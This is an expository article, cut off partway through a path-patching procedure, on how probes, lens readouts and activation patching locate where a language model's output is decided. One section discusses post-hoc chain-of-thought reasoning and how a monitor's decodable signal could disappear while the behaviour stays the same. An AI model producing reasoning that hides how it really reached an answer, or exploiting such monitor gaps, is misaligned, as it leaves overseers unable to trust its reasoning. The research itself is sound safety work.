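# Finding where a language model's output is decided: probes and counterfactual interventions

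## What does it mean for a model's output to be decided at some point?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next, then chooses one, appends it and starts again. Computing these probabilities takes dozens of rounds of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those rounds do, and they often ask where an output becomes fixed. They may be looking for a round of arithmetic, a word in the text or, when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, a step in that reasoning.

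Researchers look for where a model's output is decided in two ways. Some train a small predictor, called a probe, on the model's internal states and take the earliest state from which it can predict the output as the decision point. Others change a state and see where the change affects the output. The two methods often identify different points. Some of the disagreement is about how models work, but much of it arises because people use "decided" for claims that need quite different evidence.

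### The machinery

Most current language models are transformers. In the description that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, a transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words, word-pieces, short numbers) and turns each one into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up often in this research. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it, twice:

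vector after attention = incoming vector + attention output

vector after the layer = vector after attention + feed-forward output

The running total at one token position is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer is an activation, and we identify each activation by its layer and token position.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position, so it roughly copies information from one position to another. The feed-forward block transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the activation at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Represented but misread*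 (2026), which explains the process for psychologists, stresses that the answer comes from this one activation. Anything the network computes at other positions can affect the next token only if attention moves it to the last position.

A forward pass is one trip through all the model's layers, and it yields one token. "Where" an output is decided can refer to three scales. It can mean a layer within a forward pass, as in "the sum is there from layer 17". It can mean a token position, such as the last word of a line of verse or the line break after it. In a longer answer, it can mean a step in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) study this last scale in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, where they cut each chain into sentences and force an answer after every one. A single sentence of reasoning takes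 many forward passes, each through all the layers, so a result about layers does not translate into a result about sentences.

The first of three recurring tools is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some quantity from a frozen model's activations at one address. If the probe beats suitable baselines on fresh examples, the quantity is decodable at that address. The model only supplies the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this disconnect as a main limitation of the method, because the correlation a probe finds does not show whether the model uses that information.

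Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one input (the donor run) and saves an activation. They then run it on a different input (the recipient run), replace the activation at the chosen address with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the recipient run now produces the donor's answer, the saved activation contained information that the rest of the network uses. In steering, a less precise edit, the researcher adds a chosen vector, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, and checks whether the output changes as intended.

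### Decodable, used, settled

Pick one activation and it divides the network in two. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls the part that produces the activation the upstream system and the part that turns it into an output the downstream system. Someone who reports that the output is "decided" at this activation may mean any of the following:

- The output is decodable: a stated reader, such as a linear probe, can predict it from the activation.
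- The answer is used: the activation holds it in a form from which the downstream system works.
- The answer is settled: nothing that normally follows will change it.

Harding's criteria for saying that a state represents a property include that the state carries information about the property, that the system uses this information in its task, and that the state can be wrong. When the state is wrong, the downstream system processes the input as if it had a property it lacks. Researchers who edit a state apply the same logic by making the state wrong on purpose and checking whether the matching error appears in the output.

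A sum is enough to pull the three claims apart. Take the prompt "Calculate: 347+205 = " and suppose, for simplicity, that a model stores a number as a distance along some direction in its residual stream. Attention has just copied both operands to the last position, where the activation is

h = 347u + 205v + r,

with u and v the directions for the two operands and r everything else. No part of the model has added anything. Yet a linear regressor whose weights w satisfy w·u = 1, w·v = 1 and w·r = 0 returns 552. The sum is decodable, and it was the probe that did the adding.

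Patching at this point can mislead in a similar way. If we overwrite h with the activation from the prompt 120+310, the later layers will add those operands and the model will output 430. The patch changes the output even though the patched-in activation did not yet contain the sum, only the operands needed to compute it.

Now suppose a feed-forward block computes the sum and writes it along a new direction s, so that h gains the term 552s. The later layers may use this stored sum, or they may compute the answer from the operands. We can test this by adding 30s to h without changing anything else in it. An output of 582 means the later layers use the stored sum, while an unchanged output of 552 means they don't.

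Even when a model is already using a sum, its final answer can still change. Suppose the prompt also asks the model to show its working. If forced to answer immediately, the model would print 552. Instead, it adds column by column, leaves out the carry from 7 + 5, and gets 542.

### The same sum in real models

The directions u, v and s are a simplification, but experiments have found the stages they stand for. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) patched three-digit sums that Llama-3-8B answers in a single token.

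Overwriting the activation at the last position never transferred the donor's answer up to layer 16 and always did from layer 17 on. Overwriting all the other positions transferred it about 99% of the time in the early layers and almost never in later ones. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found the same depth with a different method. On sums of three numbers, the same model kept nearly all its accuracy when the last position could read from the others only in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers.

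These results show where the information used for the answer is located, but not whether it is the operands or already their sum, since patching the whole activation changes both. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines whether the model computes the answer at the last position or copies it there, using problems about weekdays, months and hours. Its patches suggest computation, with the number to be added arriving at layer 15 and the result appearing around layer 18. The computation is easier to see in *Assign and Add* (2026), which studies a model trained on modular addition (sums that wrap round at a fixed number). Just before the second layer's feed-forward block, the activation at the "=" sign is close to the plain sum of the two copied operand vectors, and that block then does the arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B, the better evidence that later layers use the sum itself comes from Yan's finer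 edits, which shift one digit of the result and count as successful only if the printed number changes by exactly the right amount.

The carry digit behaves differently. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, at several stages of its training. At the end of the prompt, probes recovered whether a column receives a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, against a baseline of 57%. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction did not favour the answer with the carry flipped any more than pushing it along random directions did. This result provides no evidence that the model uses the decoded carry, but it does not rule that out, because, as Dalton points out, the test would miss a mechanism spread over several tokens or layers.

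Dalton's experiments also show that a model can give a correct answer at the start but not partway through its reasoning. With no written working, two versions of the model solved 99% and 98% of a set of 100 sums. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a written solution and then demanded the answer, accuracy fell to between 17 and 22%. With the complete reasoning, it returned to 89 to 96%. The interruption may cause some of this drop, because a model stopped partway through a column calculation may give an intermediate number. Since correct answers can be lost this way, Dalton reserves "commitment" for the earliest checkpoint from which the answer stays correct. By that rule, a model that settles on a wrong answer never commits. Scalena and colleagues avoid this by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer, right or wrong.

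### What each claim leaves open

Whether an output is decodable depends on the probe used to decode it. The prompt determines the sum, so a powerful enough probe could compute 552 from the input text before the first layer has run. More generally, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's contextual word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. How easily a limited probe can extract that information changes from layer to layer.

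Whether a probe can decode a quantity also doesn't establish whether the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models that process nested brackets and found three decodable quantities, but the models used only the most recent bracket still open. Erasing the directions that encoded the other two, depth and distance, had almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens flipped the model's count, although probes recovered little from them.

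A forward pass involves no chance: the same prompt and weights give the same numbers at every layer. In that sense, the next token is fixed as soon as the prompt ends. A claim that the output was settled at some later point is informative only if it states what could have gone differently, such as a different sample of reasoning text or a correction by a later layer. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) applies the idea to layers. It uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits early, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. The evidence comes from two small models, and a revised version of the paper withdrew or narrowed several of its original claims.

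*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) defines two terms that separate decodability from use. It studies rhyming couplets, where the model must end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. An address contains a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from the activation there substantially better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activation with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. In nearly all the models tested, the line break was not a causally active planning site, including in large models where probes decoded the rhyme well from that position.

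Both definitions depend on the word "substantially", but Ma and Rui set no threshold for it. The stricter definition also includes more than its name suggests. The last word of the first line meets it in the earliest layers, where swapping the activation amounts to swapping the word in the prompt, just as patching the operands of a sum changes the sum. Finding that a site is causally active shows that the output depends on it, but doesn't establish that the model worked out the answer there or that the answer could no longer change afterwards.

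### Why the location matters

People can read a model's written reasoning as a safety check, but the value of this check depends on whether the reasoning helps produce the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes can decode a model's final answer before the reasoning starts, and that steering along the probe's direction changes the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results for the decision to call an external tool, which could in some cases be decoded before the first token of reasoning. Steering flipped that decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. These results show that an early state can influence the answer. Showing that the reasoning is only an afterthought would also require evidence that the answer was already settled, meaning that different reasoning would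 not have changed it.

A location that is suitable for monitoring may not be suitable for editing. A monitor that raises an alarm before a harmful output can use any signal that can be decoded reliably and early enough, though a signal that the model does not use could disappear while the behaviour stays the same. An edit has to change a state that later layers use, and change it enough for the effect to last. In Jacopin's tests of factual recall, the network mostly absorbed small edits within one or two layers. Only changes larger than about 1.2 times the distance between the activations for two competing facts persisted.

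Stopping a model's reasoning early saves time and money, but it depends on the answer already being settled. Scalena and colleagues cut reasoning text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy by stopping near the commitment boundary, the step where the model's confidence rises most, after which its answer stays stable. They left out problems the model could already solve without reasoning. Most of Dalton's sums were of that kind, and on them, stopping two-thirds of the way through the reasoning would have been far worse than not reasoning at all.

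## What does the first strong probe signal show?

A probing study starts with prompts on which the model gives different outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, recording each answer and the activation at one token position after every layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer to predict the answer from the activation, and score it on held-out questions. The scores typically start near chance and climb with depth. The researcher identifies the first layer whose score passes a chosen threshold, and repeats the process for any other token position of interest.

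### Fitting the probes and naming the layer

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability:

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of −log P(correct answer), usually with a penalty on large weights. With more than two possible answers, a matrix A replaces w, and softmax(Ah + b) gives one probability per answer.

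A difference-of-means probe needs no search. The researcher averages the activations for each answer and subtracts:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The difference-of-means probe predicts "yes" when w·h is larger than its value halfway between the two means. This probe and logistic regression are both linear, but they can disagree on many inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and n, where s is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The two means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference-of-means probe uses only s + n and is right 69% of the time. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and makes it right every time.

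Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Using the onset rule, researchers pick the earliest layer ℓ where score(ℓ) ≥ τ, the threshold.

The layer this rule picks depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the evidence for "yes" builds up at a perfectly steady rate through 32 layers, with the two means moving apart by 0.2 standard deviations per layer. Their separation at layer ℓ is then δ = 0.2ℓ. If the noise is equal and independent in all d = 4,096 dimensions, a difference-of-means probe trained on n examples of each answer has an accuracy of roughly

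Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 2d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2d/n comes from errors in the estimated means, and more examples shrink it. The first layer to pass the threshold is:

| Threshold | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 90% | 19 | 15 | 13 |

By construction, nothing special happens at any of these layers. A small test set adds another source of error, because the rule takes the first crossing and any of the layers checked could cross by chance. With 200 balanced test questions, a probe that guesses at random will reach 55% accuracy about 9% of the time, and a researcher checks dozens of layers.

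Whether a layer passes a threshold also depends on the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to find which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. On the same layer's activations, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0% and a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. With a 90% threshold, only the neural network would pass at that layer.

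### A probe that does the sum itself

Even with better data and a sensible threshold, a probe can compute an answer that the activation does not hold. In the toy sum 347 + 205, a linear probe with weights w returned 552 from an activation that held only the copied operands. As long as the rest of the activation has no component along w, the same weights return the correct sum for every other pair of operands, so the probe passes any held-out test. A classifier with one class per possible sum can do the same. If class c gets the score 2c(w·h) − c², which is linear in h, the correct class always scores highest.

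The probe's score at the last position stays low through the early layers, then jumps to 100% when attention copies the second operand there. The jump marks the operand's arrival, which is easy to mistake for the calculation itself. Probing for carries has the same problem. Whether 7 + 5 produces a carry depends only on whether the two digits add up to at least ten, so a linear probe that can read both digits can work out the carry itself.

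Products are harder, because no weighted sum of a and b multiplies them. Write each operand as its average m plus a deviation:

ab = m² + m(a − m) + m(b − m) + (a − m)(b − m)

A linear probe can supply every term except the last. For three-digit operands drawn uniformly and independently, m is 549.5 and those terms explain about 90% of the variance in the product. But for 347 × 205, the best such probe predicts about 1,374, while the product is 71,135. Richer encodings of the operands don't help if the activation is still the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. A probe can therefore predict the rough size of a product before the model has done any multiplication, so recovering the exact product is much better evidence that the model has multiplied.

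### What the controls catch

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical labels. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed random label, so "dog" might be a 17 wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Their selectivity measure is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

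A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from before transformers became standard, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real task.

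The control reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it. As an untrained baseline, they also ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The linear probe scored 96.3% there, only 0.3 points below its score on the trained second layer, so high accuracy alone was almost no evidence of what ELMo had learned to do with context.

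One criticism of control tasks is that they assume only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, when activations also contain word identities that some probes can easily extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity when they report only one, and proposes treating probe design as a trade-off between the two. To apply this to an onset claim, a researcher would plot the curve for several probe sizes and check whether the claimed layer stays the same.

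The random labels also have to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with early states, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

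None of these controls catches the copied operands. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Give each one a random target and a linear probe with 4,096 weights has no hope of fitting them, so the probe for the sum comes out as highly selective. Shuffling the targets doesn't help either. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used shuffled targets for probes that predict numbers, and scored each probe as

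1 − (probe error / control error)

A probe that adds two copied operands makes no errors and gets a selectivity score of 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is wrong here because the probe computes the sum itself.

An input-only baseline does reveal the problem. The same kind of probe, trained on the operands alone, also scores 100%, so the score on the activation is no evidence that the model computed anything. For ordinary text, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that predicts the model's answer from the words of the prompt. If it does as well as the probe at layer 5, the probe's score is no reason to think the answer was decided at that layer.

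### Information the model has no use for

Activations also contain a lot of information the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They compared these encoders with others trained on the same amount of data with no restriction on tense.

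For one recurrent encoder, the probe recovered tense almost equally well whether or not tense could help with the training task. Its accuracy was 82.8% after the restricted training, where tense could not help, and 82.9% after the unrestricted training, while guessing gives 50%. Most of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors and trained from scratch, accuracy fell to about 63%, and again it barely mattered whether tense could help with the task. An encoder that simply added up word vectors, ignoring word order, reached 82.4% after the unrestricted training. Compared with this rough input-only baseline, the recurrent encoder added very little.

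A second experiment removed any connection between the property and the task. The task was to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half the strings, where it did not affect the answer. The encoder solved the task perfectly, yet a probe still detected whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for always guessing the more common case. Encoders with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information, but changing the size of the probe had no consistent effect. This problem differs from Hewitt and Liang's because the information really was in the activation, and a smaller probe would not have solved it.

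Tense and the letter c were irrelevant by design, whereas studies of decision points probe for the model's own output, which the model must produce by the last layer. In a middle layer, however, an activation may hold features that merely correlate with the output, such as the topic of the question or a word that often appears in questions with the answer "no". A probe trained to predict the output will use any feature that helps. Ravichander and colleagues used small encoders from before the transformer era, so their percentages don't carry over to current models, but this part of the argument does not depend on the architecture.

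### Weaker and stronger readers

Other readers borrow parts of the model. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the simplest, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Two later readers first adjust the activation, so all three fit one formula:

readout = softmax(W · norm(f(h)))

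Here W is the model's output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. The readers differ in f:

- logit lens: f(h) = h
- tuned lens: f(h) = Ah + b, with A and b trained separately for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output
- Jacobian lens, or J-lens: f(h) = Jh, where J is the average effect of small changes at this layer on the last layer

The logit lens works when all layers write in roughly the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and compute the same thing, but the lens would show gibberish. In GPT-2, it mostly showed sensible guesses that improved with depth. One exception was a prompt with a repeated phrase that made "plasma" the obvious next word. The lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers. The model may have copied the word late, as nostalgebraist supposed, or it may have had the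 word earlier in a form the output layer couldn't read. We can't tell which from the lens alone. The logit lens fails altogether on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to the summary of earlier work in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

The tuned lens was meant to fix this. In an exploratory check on 100 yes/no prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching between the logit lens and the tuned lens had no significant effect on its results. But training a lens to predict the final output rewards guessing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every input. Without b, its readout was nearly identical to that of the logit lens.

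Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed the J-lens as an alternative. For each layer ℓ they compute

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 text samples, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. The matrix describes how a small push on an activation tends to move the model's present and later outputs. They use the lens to find words that the model is disposed to say at some point, including intermediate results that it never writes down. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers, and finally the next piece of the sentence.

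Gurnee and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of three lenses is the clearest example of readout methods disagreeing. In one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. On a scale where the last layer is 100, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. The J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it showed only fragments of words. A researcher using only the tuned lens would have placed the answer at layer 38, before the intermediate step it depends on. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and then outputs the most likely word of that kind.

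*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt written to draw out specific information. To predict the model's next token, it uses a second prompt that lists a few words, each followed by itself (cat → cat; blue → blue), and inserts the activation as the next item. The model's remaining layers then process the activation and produce the prediction. From layer 10 upward, this method predicted the final output better than the logit lens and a tuned lens in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. In the first ten layers, every method did badly.

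With other prompts the method extracts facts. Given the activation for a company's name, a Patchscope produced the name of its chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a logistic-regression probe. The comparison favored the Patchscope, since half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe, and the Patchscope got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer. The result also doesn't show that the activation contained the chief executive's name. If the activation only identifies the company, the layers after the insertion can look up the name. This is the copied-operands problem again, except that these layers can do much more than add numbers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can contribute information.

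### The J-lens on GPT-2

The J-lens has had a mixed reception outside Anthropic. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used the lens on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, measuring a concept's presence by how much more often it reached the top 100 tokens than a control concept did. On GPT-2, however, an independent, unreviewed re-implementation did worse than the logit lens, ranking the model's eventual next token lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

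This is less damaging than it sounds, because the test measured next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at that task even on Claude, and they consider this a strength. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens became known. But the J-lens also lost at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to explain away because that task is closer to its purpose. The re-implementation used at most 150 text samples, but Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat the other lenses at recovering intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the result. It remains unclear whether the lens works in small models, but either way it is a poor choice for finding when the next token becomes predictable.

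### Why the reader sets the date

If reader G can compute every function that reader F can, then with unlimited training data G scores at least as well as F at every layer, so it reaches any given threshold no later. On the same activations, a neural-network probe can therefore reach the threshold at an earlier layer than a linear probe, and a linear probe earlier than the logit lens. This can happen because the weaker reader can't use the information in the form in which it is present, or because the stronger reader computes the answer itself from other information in the activations. With limited data, the order can reverse because a larger probe may overfit.

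If a probe's first strong signal comes at layer 12, that kind of probe can read the information by layer 12 at the latest. A better-trained probe of the same kind might find it at layer 9. The signal doesn't show whether the model computed the answer before or after layer 12, or whether pushing the activation along the probe's direction would change the output.

An upper bound of this sort is still useful, and finding it takes little compute. With 1,000 prompts, 32 layers and 20 token positions, a probing study needs 1,000 forward passes, while patching every address once in every prompt takes 640,000. Probes also don't need paired inputs, so they can run on whatever text is available. Patching needs a donor prompt that differs from the original in the right way, which is easy to write for a sum but much harder for a long conversation that ends with the model refusing a request.

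Patching only where a probe finds something could miss tokens that affect the output, even though probing everywhere first takes little compute. In the middle layers of the image models that count objects, this approach would probably have left out the tokens on which the count depended. Ravichander and colleagues do say that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, which would seem to justify skipping the places where probes find nothing, but the counting example is evidence against doing so.

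## How does a counterfactual edit find the point that matters?

Activation patching, the most common counterfactual edit, copies an activation from a donor run into a recipient run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experiment on this pair has five steps:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. This is the donor run.
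2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the recipient run.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one address with the donor's activation from the same address. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the new scores with those from the two unedited runs.
5. Repeat for every other address of interest.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because otherwise the same address can hold different parts of the sentence. Attribution patching, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, avoids most of the reruns by estimating all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses gradients to predict how each replacement would change the output, so researchers often use it to choose which addresses to actually patch.

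### Measuring the effect

The usual measure starts from the logit difference, the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. Here that is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's preference:

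effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the three runs give these scores:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (Colosseum) | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Donor (Louvre) | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Patched | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. The patch moved the model halfway to the donor's preference, which was enough to change its answer. With these numbers, the answer flips once the effect passes 0.4. A flip rate therefore counts an effect of 0.39 as a failure and one of 0.41 as a complete success.

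Probabilities can also misrepresent the size of an effect. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability of "Paris" by 10 percentage points, while raising it from −1 to 1 increases it by 46. The same change in logit difference looks much more important when the model is already close to changing its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason, but they recommend checking the two answers separately because the difference can rise without any new support for "Paris". For example, if a patch damages the recipient run so that the logit for "Rome" drops from 14 to 10 while the logit for "Paris" stays at 10, the effect is 0.4.

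### Inserting a state and removing one

Every patch replaces one state with another. Suppose we are studying how the model arrives at "Paris", and we have one intact run and one in which we corrupted the landmark's name. Copying a state from the intact run into the corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted state into the intact run, called noising, tests whether the original state was necessary.

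These tests can give opposite results. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C produces the answer using input from A and B:

| What C needs | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

A researcher who only restores states would miss A in the first arrangement, and one who only corrupts them would miss it in the second. Both arrangements occur in real transformers. One attention head may depend on another, and some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

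When both prompts have a definite answer, as with the Louvre and the Colosseum, one patch can test both necessity and sufficiency. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the old state was necessary for "Rome" and the new one was sufficient for "Paris". If the patched model gives neither city, the old state was necessary but the new one was not sufficient.

A state is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the recipient run. The Colosseum prompt still supplies "is in", so the donor's state doesn't need to contain the question. A state from a late layer also contains the results of earlier computation. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that recognises the combination. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but only because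 the head had already copied "Nobel" in the donor run.

Researchers can also use a cruder test that needs no second prompt, in which they replace a state with zeros or with its average over many texts. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zeros put the network in a condition it does not normally encounter. If an answer disappears after such an edit, it may have depended on the removed information, or the edit may have disrupted the later layers in some unrelated way.

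### Why the strongest effect can be uninformative

When researchers replace the whole residual stream at one position, the architecture often determines in advance which layer patching works best at, so that layer may not be where the output is decided.

The output layer uses only the last position, so replacing the activation there after the last layer must reproduce the donor's scores exactly, and the effect is 1. Replacing the landmark's activation before the first layer is the same as typing a different landmark (if we treat each name as one token), so this effect is also 1.

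Patches at the opposite ends, just as predictably, do nothing. Before the first layer, the last position contains only the word "in", which is the same in both prompts. After the last layer, no attention layers remain to carry information away from the landmark's position.

Only the layers in between can tell us something about the model. Here are some invented effects for a 32-layer model:

| Patch after layer | Landmark's position | Last position |
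|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 32 (final) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The peaks at layers 0 and 32 would appear in any model of this depth. We learn from the table that the hand-off, in which control of the answer passes from the landmark to the last position, happens between about layers 12 and 20. In Yan's experiments with three-digit sums, the last position took over between layers 16 and 17.

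The choice of measure affects how abrupt a hand-off looks. If the answer flipped at an effect of 0.4 for every pair of prompts, patching the last position in this table after layer 14 would never change the answer, and patching it after layer 16 always would. The underlying effect rises much more gradually.

The two curves also need not cross. If the landmark's position lost its influence by layer 10 and the last position gained none until layer 20, the information would have to be elsewhere in the layers between. It might be at another word, or spread over several positions so that no single patch could transfer it.

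As with Yan's sums, a hand-off doesn't show what information has reached the last position. After layer 18, that information could be "Paris" or only "Louvre".

### How the second prompt determines what a patch finds

Patching can only detect what differs between two prompts. If we compare "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation, we find where the model represents the language. If we compare the original with the Louvre prompt, we find where the model handles the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find where the model represents which fact the prompt asks for.

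Swapping activations between two prompts doesn't reveal components that do the same job in both. For example, a component that prepares the model to name some country does so for both "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", so swapping its activation changes nothing, even if the answer depends on it.

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice had a large effect on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John", almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" mainly alters which name is the right one to copy,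 while changing the other two alters the names themselves.

### From a place to a route

An ordinary patch can affect the output through every later component. Suppose replacing head A changes the answer and a later head B reads from A. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching can distinguish these cases, but ordinary patching can't.

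*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied the John and Mary task, describes how to isolate the route from one head (the sender) to a later component (the receiver):

1. Save the attention heads' outputs on both prompts.
2. Rerun the recipient prompt with the donor's output at the sender. Hold all other heads at their original recipient values, and record the activation that the receiver would now have.
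3. Run the recipient prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

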